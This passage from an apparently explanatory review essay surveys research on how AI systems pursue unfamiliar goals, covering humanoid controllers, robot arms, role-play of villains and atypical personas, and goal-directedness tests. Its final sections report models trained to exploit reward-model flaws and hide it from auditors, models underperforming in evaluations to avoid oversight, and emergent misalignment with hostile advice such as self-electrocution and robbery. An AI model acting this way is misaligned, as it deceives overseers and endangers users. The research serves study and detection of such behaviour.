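| Crawling | 8 | 48 | 54 |
| Rotating | 6 | 40 | 85 |
| Jumping | 1 | 38 | 74 |
| Handstand | 1 | 16 | 1 |

Meta Motivo did best at standing and upright walking, which people do all the time, and worst at the handstand. But the planner failed at the handstand too, so Meta Motivo's low score may only mean that handstands are hard. Rotating, jumping and moving in a crouch are better evidence of a skew toward human-typical goals, because the planner did them well. On two of the rotation tasks, Meta Motivo scored 3% and 1%, while the planner scored 73% and 80%.

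The study breaks down the recordings by source, not by type of movement, so deciding which tasks are near them involves some guesswork. It takes little guesswork to see walking backwards in a crouch as an unfamiliar combination of familiar movements. Meta Motivo scored 88% for walking backwards upright and 75% for walking forwards in a crouch, but only 23% for walking backwards in a crouch, where the planner scored 98%. It did better on other combinations, averaging 74% when it had to walk forwards with its arms at set heights.

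Averages for a whole category can mislead. Meta Motivo scored 90% at holding one face-down crawling position but 8% at moving in that position at about 2 metres per second, which is faster than most people walk. The planner's score also fell, from 76% to 22%, so the speed explains much of the drop.

The arm-raising tasks are harder to interpret. The body had to stand still with each wrist low (under 0.8 metres), at middle height (1.4 to 1.6 metres) or high (above 1.8 metres). The planner scored between 51% and 74% when neither wrist had to be high, but no more than 15% when at least one did. Meta Motivo scored between 28% and 50% when at least one wrist had to be at middle height, and between 61% and 102% otherwise, although several of its scores varied widely between training runs.

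People seldom stand still with a hand at about shoulder height, which may be why Meta Motivo did poorly at this. But the middle band also spans only 20 centimetres, while the low band spans 80 and the high band has no upper limit. A summary of 256 numbers could easily represent a narrow band imprecisely, whether or not people hold their hands there. Testing an equally narrow band at hip height, where hands usually hang, would help separate the two explanations.

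The controller also failed to reach some poses that were in the recordings. In another test, it had to reach 50 exact poses, all from human recordings. It reached many of the standing poses every time but never reached any of the eight lying and sitting poses, although it came fairly close to some. TD3 reached all eight every time, and the planner reached each in at least 55% of its attempts. As with text, a few examples may not be enough to learn a behaviour that makes up only a small share of the data.

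Training directly on the reward removed much of this unevenness. Out of a possible 300 points, TD3 scored 251 on the handstand and averaged 251 on upright walking and running. Most of its practice began from poses in the human recordings, but it was not rewarded for moving like a person. The gap appeared when a controller had to pursue the goal immediately, using only what it had already learned.

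### What happened without the human data

Tirinzoni and colleagues trained the humanoid by the plain forward-backward method, without the human recordings that could bias it toward human behavior. It reached only 10% of the best score on reward functions and none of the target poses. It learned roughly how to stand up, but not how to stay standing.

The reason is that the plain method explores by adding random noise to each command, and this body takes 69 commands 30 times a second. Random noise almost never produces a step, let alone a cartwheel. The controller therefore trains on little except falling, learns features that distinguish little except ways of falling, and uses those features to choose its next actions. The penalty for departing from human movement breaks this cycle by drawing the controller toward states in which a body can do something useful.

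The researchers also tried METRA, which explicitly rewards an agent for developing behaviours that differ from one another, but this did not solve the problem. In every run, the humanoid learned to fall over and lie still in different positions, which were diverse behaviours by METRA's measure. It learned to travel in different directions only when the researchers chose which differences mattered, by restricting METRA to the velocity of the pelvis.

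Controllers for simpler bodies depend less on demonstrations. On a two-legged walker, a controller trained with the forward-backward method on data from a program that sought out novel states reached 52% of the score of controllers trained for each reward. Adding demonstrations raised this to 60%, and a penalty for departing from them raised it to 71%. The demonstrations came from other trained controllers rather than people, so the benefit doesn't depend on the movement being human.

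Without the human data, the controller had almost no competence on a difficult body, so the data did not deprive it of a general competence. This also makes it hard to tell whether Meta Motivo couldn't perform the strange movements or the penalty had discouraged them, because removing the penalty from the start also removes the exploration it guides. A fairer test would remove the penalty after training and let the controller practice briefly on an unusual reward. If it improved much faster than TD3 does from scratch, it probably already had most of the necessary skill.

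### Unusual instructions in a familiar scene

Many robots receive their goals in words. Developers build vision-language-action models by taking a model pretrained on images and text and training it on demonstrations of a robot at work. A common test, LIBERO, puts a simulated robot arm in scenes such as a table with dishes. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) keeps those scenes but changes the instructions. Its benchmark, LIBERO-CF, contains 50 feasible tasks that the demonstrations for a scene rarely or never showed. For example, if the arm always picked up one bowl in the demonstrations, the new instruction might name an object that had only been in the background.

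They recorded how often the gripper touched the object named in the instruction, which they call the grounding rate, and how often the arm completed the task. They also counted how often it carried out the scene's original task instead. The results for three models, in percent, were these:

| Model | Success on standard LIBERO | Grounding rate on new tasks | Success on new tasks | Completed the original task instead |
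|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 4.7 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 28.8 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

People move background objects all the time, so the new objectives are ordinary by human standards and unfamiliar only relative to the demonstrations for that scene. Fang and colleagues point out that similar tasks may well appear in the models' earlier, broader training. The skew here thus comes largely from the narrow final stage of training, and even a model pretrained on highly varied human data can acquire it.

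Fang and colleagues explain the failures with a formula much like the one that McCoy and colleagues used for ciphers. For an action a, a camera image o and an instruction l,

P(a | o, l) ∝ P(a | o) × P(l | a, o)

The first factor is how likely the action is given the scene alone, and the second is how well the instruction fits the action. If a scene always appeared with the same task in training, the first factor can outweigh the second, just as a word's likelihood can outweigh the letters of a coded message. The models behaved as if the scene mattered more than the instruction. With no instruction, π0.5 still completed 51.7% of the standard tasks and OpenVLA-OFT completed 69.1%.

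To find out how much of the failure came from this interference, the researchers removed the original task's object from 15 of the scenes and kept the new instructions the same. Averaged across the three models, the grounding rate rose from 39.0% to 64.4% and the success rate from 20% to 40%. So the arms could carry out many of the new tasks that they had failed to attempt. Success was still far below the standard scores, which suggests that the arms also lacked practice with the new objects.

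Some of the interference can be removed without new demonstrations of the unusual tasks. Fang and colleagues' remedy compares the action that a model would take with the instruction to the action that it would take from the image alone, and exaggerates the difference:

action = image-only action + ω × (instructed action − image-only action)

If the model would move the gripper 10 centimetres to the right given only the image, and 8 centimetres given the instruction as well, then setting ω to 3 moves it 10 + 3 × (8 − 10) = 4 centimetres. With a separately trained image-only model, this method raised π0.5's grounding rate to 46.3% and its success rate to 21.7%. On real robots, it raised success by an average of 17.2 percentage points.

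One group of standard LIBERO tasks suggests a more basic remedy. The scene stays the same across these tasks, and only the instruction indicates which of several goals to pursue. The three models completed between 96% and 98% of the tasks with the instruction, and between 3% and 10% without it. Because the scene didn't reveal the goal, the models had to learn to use the instruction during training. Although the demonstrations covered all of these goals, demonstrating several goals in each scene may do more to make a robot follow a new instruction than demonstrating a single goal many times.

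## Playing villains and unlikely people

A user can also ask a language model to adopt a persona, a character with its own traits and aims, such as a saint, a swindler or a conservative who wants higher taxes. The model still answers in plain English and follows the usual rules of conversation, so only the character's aims are unfamiliar.

### Heroes, egoists and villains

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested how well leading models of 2025 could play characters of differing morality. Their benchmark, Moral RolePlay, takes characters and scenes from fiction and sorts the characters into four levels: moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean, the reformed convict of *Les Misérables*; characters who are flawed but good; egoists, who put their own interests first without necessarily wishing anyone harm; and villains, such as Joffrey Baratheon, a sadistic boy king. The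 test uses 200 characters from each level. Each prompt describes the character and the scene, and tells the model that it is an expert actor.

A second language model then looks for moments when the performance departs from the character, and rates each lapse from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score is

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

where D is the sum of the ratings, Dₘ is the highest of them, and T is the number of times the character speaks. The last term compensates longer performances for having more chances to go wrong. A character who speaks six times, with one lapse rated 3 and another rated 2, scores 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.1.

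The table shows the average scores across all the models, along with each level's share of the 54,591 portrayals in the full dataset.

| Level | Share of dataset | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 23.6% | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 46.3% | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 27.5% | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.6% | 2.62 |

The models played villains noticeably worse than paragons, but they could still play them. The gap was 0.59 points, roughly the deduction for one extra minor lapse. Most of the drop came between flawed-but-good characters and egoists, who are selfish but not truly malicious. Reasoning before answering nearly closed several of the gaps in ciphers and board games, but it did not help here, as villains scored 2.59 without it and 2.57 with it.

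Yi and colleagues also averaged the penalties for each character trait. Among villains, the averages were highest for hypocrisy (3.55), deceit (3.54) and selfishness (3.52). They argue that these traits are hard to portray because they directly oppose what developers train assistants to be. The pattern is not fully consistent, since loyal paragons had a slightly higher average penalty (3.43) than cruel villains (3.33).

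In one scene, Maeve, a manipulative fairy queen, wants to get into the tower of Erawan, a paranoid king. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 handled this poorly, writing a shouting match with open insults from Maeve and physical threats from Erawan. GLM-4.6, a Chinese model that played villains best overall, had the two characters use hints and provocations instead. Claude was willing to write villains but made them too crude. Yi and colleagues suspect that safety training penalises deceptive language more heavily than ordinary aggression.

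### Why scarcity is a poor explanation for villains

Human writing is full of villains, in novels, court reports and histories, which counts against a scarcity of examples as the reason models play them poorly. The proportions in the dataset also count against it. Egoists are slightly more common there than paragons, yet the models scored half a point lower when playing them. Villains are about a tenth as common as egoists, yet the models scored only 0.09 points lower on villains than on egoists. Fiction is only part of what models learn from, but if practice determined how well they acted, their scores should have dropped most between egoists and villains.

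Yi and colleagues instead blame safety training, the part of post-training that teaches a model to be honest and harmless. Their evidence is indirect because they tested only finished assistants. For example, they point out that Claude models have a reputation for strong safety training and do much better in general conversation than at playing villains. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.1 tied for first in a public chatbot ranking but came fourteenth out of 18 at playing villains.

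In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations by varying familiarity and morality independently. They wrote detailed profiles of 109 characters from well-known films and series and 102 newly invented ones, about half of them immoral, and had five open models play them. In scenes with several characters, the models scored 1.7 to 4.5 points higher with invented characters than with famous ones, but the difference was statistically significant for only one model. They scored 5.9 to 9.2 points lower in scenes with mostly immoral characters than in scenes with mostly moral ones, and all of these differences were significant.

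Rewriting the profiles had a similar effect. When the researchers made moral characters immoral, scores fell by about 20 points in the two models they tried, but making immoral characters moral raised scores by only 2 to 3 points. The rewriting may have caused part of the drop, since a patched-together profile could lower scores whichever way the character was changed.

An invented character is a new individual, but its traits and motives appear in thousands of other stories. The profile also supplied the details, so this result doesn't show that models can play kinds of people nobody has written about. It does fit the idea that how well a model plays a character depends more on how rare the traits and motives are than on how rare their combination is.

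Jun and colleagues also compared two stages of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which often follows, trains it on pairs of answers to favour the better one. Before DPO, the model's score for staying in character was 15.9 for moral characters and 13.4 for immoral ones, which was not a significant difference. After DPO, the scores were 16.7 and 7.0. Lack of ability probably doesn't explain the drop, because the model played immoral characters better before DPO. It also hadn't become a worse writer in general, since its storylines improved for both groups.

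Their remedy needs no further training. It amplifies the influence of the suppressed parts of the profile while the model writes, much as Fang and colleagues exaggerated an instruction's effect on a robot arm. This narrowed the gap without worsening the portrayal of moral characters, which again suggests that the model still had much of the ability.

The same reluctance appears when a model has to choose an action. *RoleCDE* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models roles to play and dilemmas that set a value belonging to the role against an ethical one. In one, a trade compliance officer must decide whether to report a minor problem that could delay an urgent shipment. Models favoured the role's value in 13% to 59% of their choices, and 12 of the 17 did so less than half the time. Making the dilemmas harder changed the choices little, but fine-tuning on role-consistent answers shifted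 them while preserving general ability.

A low score on this test doesn't always mean the model played the role badly. GPT-4o wrote each role's values to oppose the ethical ones, but a real compliance officer might well report the problem.

### People whose views do not match their group

Safety training gives a model no obvious reason to avoid playing a liberal who wants more military spending. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, called such a persona incongruous, meaning that one of its traits makes another less likely in survey data. But they also found that 44.5% of Americans who identify as liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

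They took 60 opinions about politics, race and gender from Pew Research Center surveys. Seven models wrote statements as someone who held one of these opinions, with or without a specified group identity. GPT-4 judged which side of the issue each statement supported, and its judgements agreed closely with those of human raters. The table shows the average percentage of statements that supported the side the model was told to take.

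| Topic | Opinion alone | Opinion typical of the group | Opinion unusual for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6 | 92.5 | 75.9 |
| Race | 89.3 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Gender | 83.8 | 82.8 | 78.1 |

On average, the models were 9.7 percentage points less steerable toward incongruous personas than toward typical ones. They could argue for an opinion when the prompt gave only that opinion, and did worse only when it also placed the person in a group that doesn't usually hold it. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that the models overgeneralize from the group, so they tend to write the opinion most of its members hold even when the prompt states the opposite. GPT-4 made the same kind of error with ciphers when it replaced an unlikely word in the coded message with a more likely one.

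Scarcity is a better explanation here than it was for villains, and the effect of post-training suggests the same. Liu and colleagues tested Tulu 2, an open model, with and without DPO. Averaged over the three topics, DPO raised scores for incongruous personas by between 5 and 6 points, about as much as for typical ones, whereas it had halved the score for staying in character with Jun and colleagues' immoral characters. The gap between typical and incongruous personas was also much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 2 (6 to 7 points) than in the 7-billion one (about 15), as one would expect if limited ability caused the gap. In Llama 2-Chat, though, size made almost no difference.

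Models sometimes scored high by writing a narrow range of statements. GPT-3.5 was the most steerable of the seven models and showed almost no gap outside politics, but its statements were the least varied.

In *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in newer open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They gave each model a survey respondent's backstory and asked it to predict that person's answers. In 61% of their data, the respondent was unlikely in the sense that their view differed from the most common one in the group.

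Chu and colleagues describe ordinary models as falling back on generic answers for atypical people, but their scores show only a small difference. Mistral predicted 28.5% of answers correctly for typical respondents and 26.8% for atypical ones, and Qwen predicted 29.3% and 27.8%. Many of the questions have three or four possible answers, so both models were close to guessing, which left little room for a gap between the two groups.

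Their own method trains the model over several turns of dialogue, returning the persona to its stated views at each turn. It raised Mistral's accuracy to 40.6% for typical respondents and 38.2% for atypical ones, so the training helped both groups by similar amounts. The researchers examined about 400 errors and attributed 36% to the persona fading as the conversation went on, and only 12.5% to the model making a contradictory person consistent. Much of the apparent difficulty with unlikely people may therefore come from a general difficulty in keeping up any persona.

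### Telling inability from disinclination

A model that plays a manipulator badly may lack the ability to do better, or its training may have discouraged it from doing so. Comparing the same model at different stages of training can help tell these explanations apart.

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* by having models summarize short documents, a task they can certainly do. Some documents made claims that conflicted with what the model had learned, and a faithful summary had to report those claims as written. After supervised fine-tuning, the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 faithfully summarized 90.9% of such documents on unsafe or socially sensitive subjects. After DPO, it did so for only 36.3%, and in 46.9% of cases it reversed the claim without telling the reader.

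The gap in faithfulness between agreeable and disagreeable claims also grew with model size, from 7 percentage points in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 26 in the 70-billion-parameter version. If the smaller model's gap came from a lack of ability, the larger model should have had a smaller gap.

In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) studied how models answer people who describe their problems on Reddit. Human advisers sometimes comfort, challenge or just explain what to do, whereas three leading models reassured people in at least 91% of their replies. In OLMo 3, a small open model, the share of reassuring replies was 26.9% in the base model, before any post-training, 70.2% after supervised fine-tuning and 74.0% in the finished assistant.

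The reassuring manner thus came largely from post-training, but training against it did not immediately restore the model's ability to challenge people well. When the researchers taught the finished model to imitate human replies, it challenged people far more often. But where the human adviser had offered a constructive challenge, 57% to 68% of the model's replies were harsh and offered no way forward. As with the shouting match between Maeve and Erawan, the model produced a cruder version of what the situation called for. A model can be both disinclined to do something and bad at it, because it gets little practice at what its training discourages.

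Kumar and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict which approach a situation called for from the model's internal state just before it began to write. Averaged over the three constructive approaches, the probe was right 65.4% of the time, but the model's replies took the right approach only 30.8% of the time. For situations that called for a challenge, the figures were 75% and 5%. The model encoded the right approach much more accurately than it expressed it. Training on well-chosen replies and then on feedback about their quality raised the replies' accuracy from 30.8% to 44.9%, while the probe's accuracy hardly changed.

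This looks like strong evidence of disinclination, but a probe given only the model's initial representation of the words, before any further processing, was already right 59.9% of the time. Much of the information was therefore in the post's wording, and a probe's ability to extract it doesn't show that the model uses it.

Researchers without access to a model's earlier versions or internal state can compare how it handles the parts of a task with how it handles the whole. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, used this comparison to measure goal-directedness, which they define as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. The measure is

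GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

The models worked with three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In one task, they had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The measuring tool had a typical error of 10%, so a model needed to measure each block several times. Everitt and colleagues first tested how accurately the model estimated a block's height when that was its only task. They then simulated the tower the model would build if it made full use of that ability.

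Suppose two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, the model would reach 17.5 if it fully used its ability, and it builds one of 16.5. Its score is (16.5 − 15) / (17.5 − 15), or 0.6. A model that measures badly can still score 1 by doing as well as its poor measurements allow.

Other tasks required dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random errors and irrelevant Wikipedia passages added. Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task for each number of blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest.

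Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but did not. One of its readings was 11.32 centimetres, taller than any block could be. GPT-4o almost always built a specified set of towers correctly, but when it also had to choose which towers to build, it did no better than the other models. The larger tasks' longer text did not explain the difference. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained far below what its abilities allowed.

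These models are now old, so the method matters more than the scores. The method assumes that the model makes a full effort on the small tasks. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes underperform in evaluations, arguably to avoid modification or oversight. A model that held back equally on the small tasks and the full task would appear fully goal-directed.

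*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that, under an unqualified behavioural definition, any agent counts as directed toward anything it cannot influence. Everitt and colleagues' score would be undefined for such a goal, because an agent using its full ability would achieve no more than one acting at random, which would make the formula's denominator zero.

Everitt and colleagues tested only ordinary goals, but their method could also be applied to villains and strange goals. A researcher could test whether a model can detect a lie, work out what Erawan believes and write a persuasive half-truth, and then check whether it uses these abilities when it plays Maeve. The researcher could also ask a model to build two towers that differ in height by exactly 1.7 centimetres instead of two equal ones, which requires the same measuring and stacking.

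### Speaking for an end and achieving it

A model can play a character faithfully without achieving the character's goal. In the original story, Maeve tries to seduce Erawan to get into the tower, and he turns her down. A model could play both characters perfectly and leave her outside, or get her in by making him behave out of character. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) scores how well a model embodies a professional or social role separately from how well it carries out the task. The tests with villains and immoral characters scored only the acting, not whether a lie would deceive anyone or a plan would work. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how good a model would be at deceiving people.

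The model doesn't need to adopt the character's goals either. In all of these tests, its task was to follow an instruction to speak as someone. Even a model fine-tuned to be a particular character can behave fluently in that persona with little change in what it treats as true, according to *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026).

The characters' goals were also familiar. Villains want thrones, money and revenge, and people have written a great deal about how to get them. The hawkish liberal combines two common positions. The bakery manager who wants only to move loaves past the town clock would be a stranger case. A judge would have no novels about such a person to compare the performance with, but success would be easier to measure, because a researcher could put the model in charge of a simulated bakery and count the loaves that pass the clock.

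## Models trained to pursue an odd objective

A model asked to play a villain stops when the conversation ends, but fine-tuning changes the model itself. Researchers have used fine-tuning to give models objectives that no customer would want, often to practise detecting them. These models match the orthogonality thesis more closely than a role-playing model does, because they can pursue the odd objective without any mention of it in the prompt.

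### A model that exploits its examiner's flaws

Developers often post-train an assistant with a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of human raters. If the reward model has a flaw, such as overrating flattery, the assistant can learn to exploit it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), researchers at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Haiku to exploit such flaws and to hide that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment with Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

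The flaws were fictional, and many were arbitrary quirks of style. Reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes that included chocolate, even for onion soup, and to camelCase variable names in Python, where snake_case is normal. They supposedly also rewarded needless decimals, and in one transcript the assistant told a user that July has 31.0 days.

Training had three stages. The first used next-token prediction, as in pretraining, on synthetic documents describing 52 of these biases. This taught the model about the biases without giving it practice at exploiting them.

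In the second stage, Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model to exploit the biases. For each ordinary user request, they sampled six answers, four of them with an instruction to maximize the reward model's score. They then counted the biases each answer exploited. An onion soup recipe with chocolate and 4.0 onions, for example, would get two points, and a normal recipe none. They used DPO to train the model to favour the two answers with the most points over the two with the fewest. The original Anthropic study had used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning at this stage.

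In the third stage, Claude devised conversations meant to extract a confession, and the researchers trained the model to favour answers that revealed nothing. Confessions then fell almost to zero. One of the fictional biases gave an extremely low score to admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour, so concealment also served the objective.

To test whether the model had learned a general objective or just a set of habits, Sheshadri and colleagues kept five biases out of the second stage. After DPO, the model exploited these five more often too. When they instead used supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers, the model exploited the biases it had trained on more and the other five less. They suspect their filter missed some examples in which one of the five was relevant but unused, so imitating those examples taught the model to leave it out.

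The documents had already described the five biases, so they were new only to the second stage. In a stricter test, a news article in the prompt revealed a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points, and the model answered a question about a different article. The researchers compared how often the model adopted the preference when the news article attributed it to a reward model and when it attributed it to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. Training widened this difference by 11 percentage points in the original Haiku model. In Llama, the increase was small and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. This is modest evidence for Haiku, and weak evidence for Llama, that the models would pursue the objective beyond the biases they had read about.

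A pretrained model can take up an aim that no person has, such as raising a reward model's score by putting chocolate in soup. The aim is still broadly familiar, since students also learn an examiner's whims and write to please them, and the model learned it from documents in ordinary English. Only the documents' claims about reward models connect chocolate, camelCase and needless decimals. Without the documents, a model that had practised the other 46 biases could not have guessed the five it had not practised. The description therefore played a large part in turning separate habits into one objective.

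The model also showed some sign of a common internal mechanism. Sheshadri and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler features. They found one feature that was active when the model exploited several unrelated biases and when it read the training documents. In the original Llama, this feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including text about machine learning. The model seems to have connected the biases through something it had already learned.

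### Objectives taught by example alone

Models can also learn a hidden behaviour without reading a description of it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties. For each behaviour, they trained some copies on 40,000 documents describing it and others on 3,000 conversations demonstrating it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Both methods worked for every behaviour. But the model that wrote the demonstrations had been told which behaviour to show, and flatterers and partisans are common in human text.

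Models can also learn more arbitrary rules this way. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 small models that another team had trained to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car, from a list of attributes. Each model followed a hidden decision tree with up to four levels. With a two-level tree, for example, a model might accept a car with low mileage only if it is also blue. These models had learned from one-word answers without explanations.

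An objective can even take the form of an equation. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to choose between investment portfolios according to

V = μ − βR

where μ is a portfolio's expected return, R is its risk and β sets how much the risk counts. If β is 2, a portfolio with a return of 8 and a risk of 3 is worth 2, and one with a return of 5 and a risk of 1 is worth 3, so the model should favour the safer one. The training adjusted the model's odds of choosing each portfolio to match the difference in value. The researchers tried two values of β and tested the results on choices that were not in the training data. Curves based on the formula fitted the models' preferences almost perfectly, with R² values of 0.9992 and 0.9935, where 1 is a perfect fit.

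These results support the view that training can install nearly any objective, at least when the objective is a criterion for choosing between two answers. Caution about risk is a very human trait, but the method doesn't seem to require a familiar formula. However, none of the tasks required the model to plan toward its objective over many steps.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour far outside the training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security vulnerability. The model then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested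 violence as a way to make quick money and advocated the eradication of humanity.

They also ran controls, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. The educational examples also contained vulnerabilities, so insecure code alone can't have caused the hostility, and the apparent reason for writing it mattered too.

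The fine-tuning data did not have to be code either. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training on the wrong answers produced broad misalignment, but training on the correct ones did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a version of GPT-4o trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

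Even models with strong emergent misalignment misbehave only part of the time. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports tests of three models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data. The models gave eight answers to each of 168 prompts from outside their training subject, and 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the answers were misaligned.

Wang and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning merely removes the restraints of safety training and exposes hostility underneath. They used a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Before fine-tuning, 7% of its answers counted as misaligned, but these came from a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. After training on wrong answers, it became about as broadly misaligned as the safety-trained version did.

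Wang and colleagues also trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model saw no bad examples to imitate, only a numerical score for each of its answers, yet it too became broadly misaligned. In their reasoning, some of these models referred to a "bad boy" persona or to DAN, a character that users invented to get around ChatGPT's restrictions. They conclude that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. Training the model to give bad advice about cars, a narrow and peculiar objective, produced a broad and familiar one.

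### Training as the choice of a character

One explanation, from *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), is that a model learns in pretraining to simulate the people, fictional characters and machines in its data, and post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. On this account, training the model on an answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it.

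The reasoning has the same form as the explanations of errors in ciphers and robot control:

P(character | examples) ∝ P(examples | character) × P(character)

Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that the Assistant is well-meaning rather than malicious, and that a malicious programmer is 40 times as likely to slip a vulnerability into code. One training example of this cuts the odds to about 2.5 to 1, and a second makes them about 16 to 1 in favour of malice. Since malicious characters also tend to lie and threaten people, the model begins to do so on other subjects. But if the user asks for insecure code, a well-meaning programmer would also provide it, so the examples barely change the odds. Developers therefore try to prevent emergent misalignment with inoculation prompting, in which they add a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts so that the behaviour no longer suggests bad character.

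The account also covers cases without malice. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), in which Betley and other researchers fine-tuned a model to use archaic bird names. The model then said that the US had 38 states, which was correct between 1876 and 1889. Old bird names are evidence that the speaker lives in the nineteenth century, and such a speaker would say there are 38 states.

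A character selected by training need not be human or have human goals. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, a remark about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips. They consider it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged this goal, but it is common in stories about AI takeovers. The standard example of an alien goal is therefore well represented in human text. If training only selects characters, their goals are limited to those people have written about, which include many that nobody wants.

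Training on documents can add to the characters a model is able to play. Marks and colleagues describe a model trained on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to be Pangolin, the model responded in German, although it had seen no demonstrations. The documents about reward models may similarly have given the model what it needed to play an assistant that panders to them. If so, even the strange objective in the auditing experiment belonged to a character that the model first read about and then learned to play.

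### Evidence that the characters were there already

If fine-tuning selects a character, the model should already contain some trace of it. Wang and colleagues looked for such a trace with a sparse autoencoder trained on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. Of its 2.1 million features, they found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. Amplifying the most influential, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better. According to Marks and colleagues, the feature is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents.

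A feature found by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning might describe the change without having caused it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids this problem by extracting the relevant directions in the model's internal activity before any misaligned version exists, then comparing their effects with those of matched random directions. The results support the view that the cause existed before fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that such directions form early in pretraining and can still steer the model after post-training.

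Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of these features in the text. In four open-weight models, they found features that, when amplified, could raise misalignment to as much as 62%. They then searched a million web documents for the text most associated with these features, and found recurring stories of villains, domination and harmful agency.

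*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that when a model is fine-tuned on third-person stories about human characters, the characters' traits can transfer to the Assistant, even though the stories give no direct evidence about the Assistant. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning helps predict how aligned its answer to that question will be afterwards.

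Together, these studies are good evidence that human characters shape how fine-tuning generalizes. But they may exaggerate how much of a model's behaviour those characters explain, because researchers mostly trained behaviours that already suggest a recognizable type of person. Marks and colleagues also warn that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would find them more often.

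### When no character comes with the behaviour

A model can often learn the narrow behaviour without becoming broadly misaligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. The models mastered the target task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early usually avoided the misalignment while keeping over 90% of task performance. This is hard to explain if learning to write insecure code requires the model to take on a malicious character.

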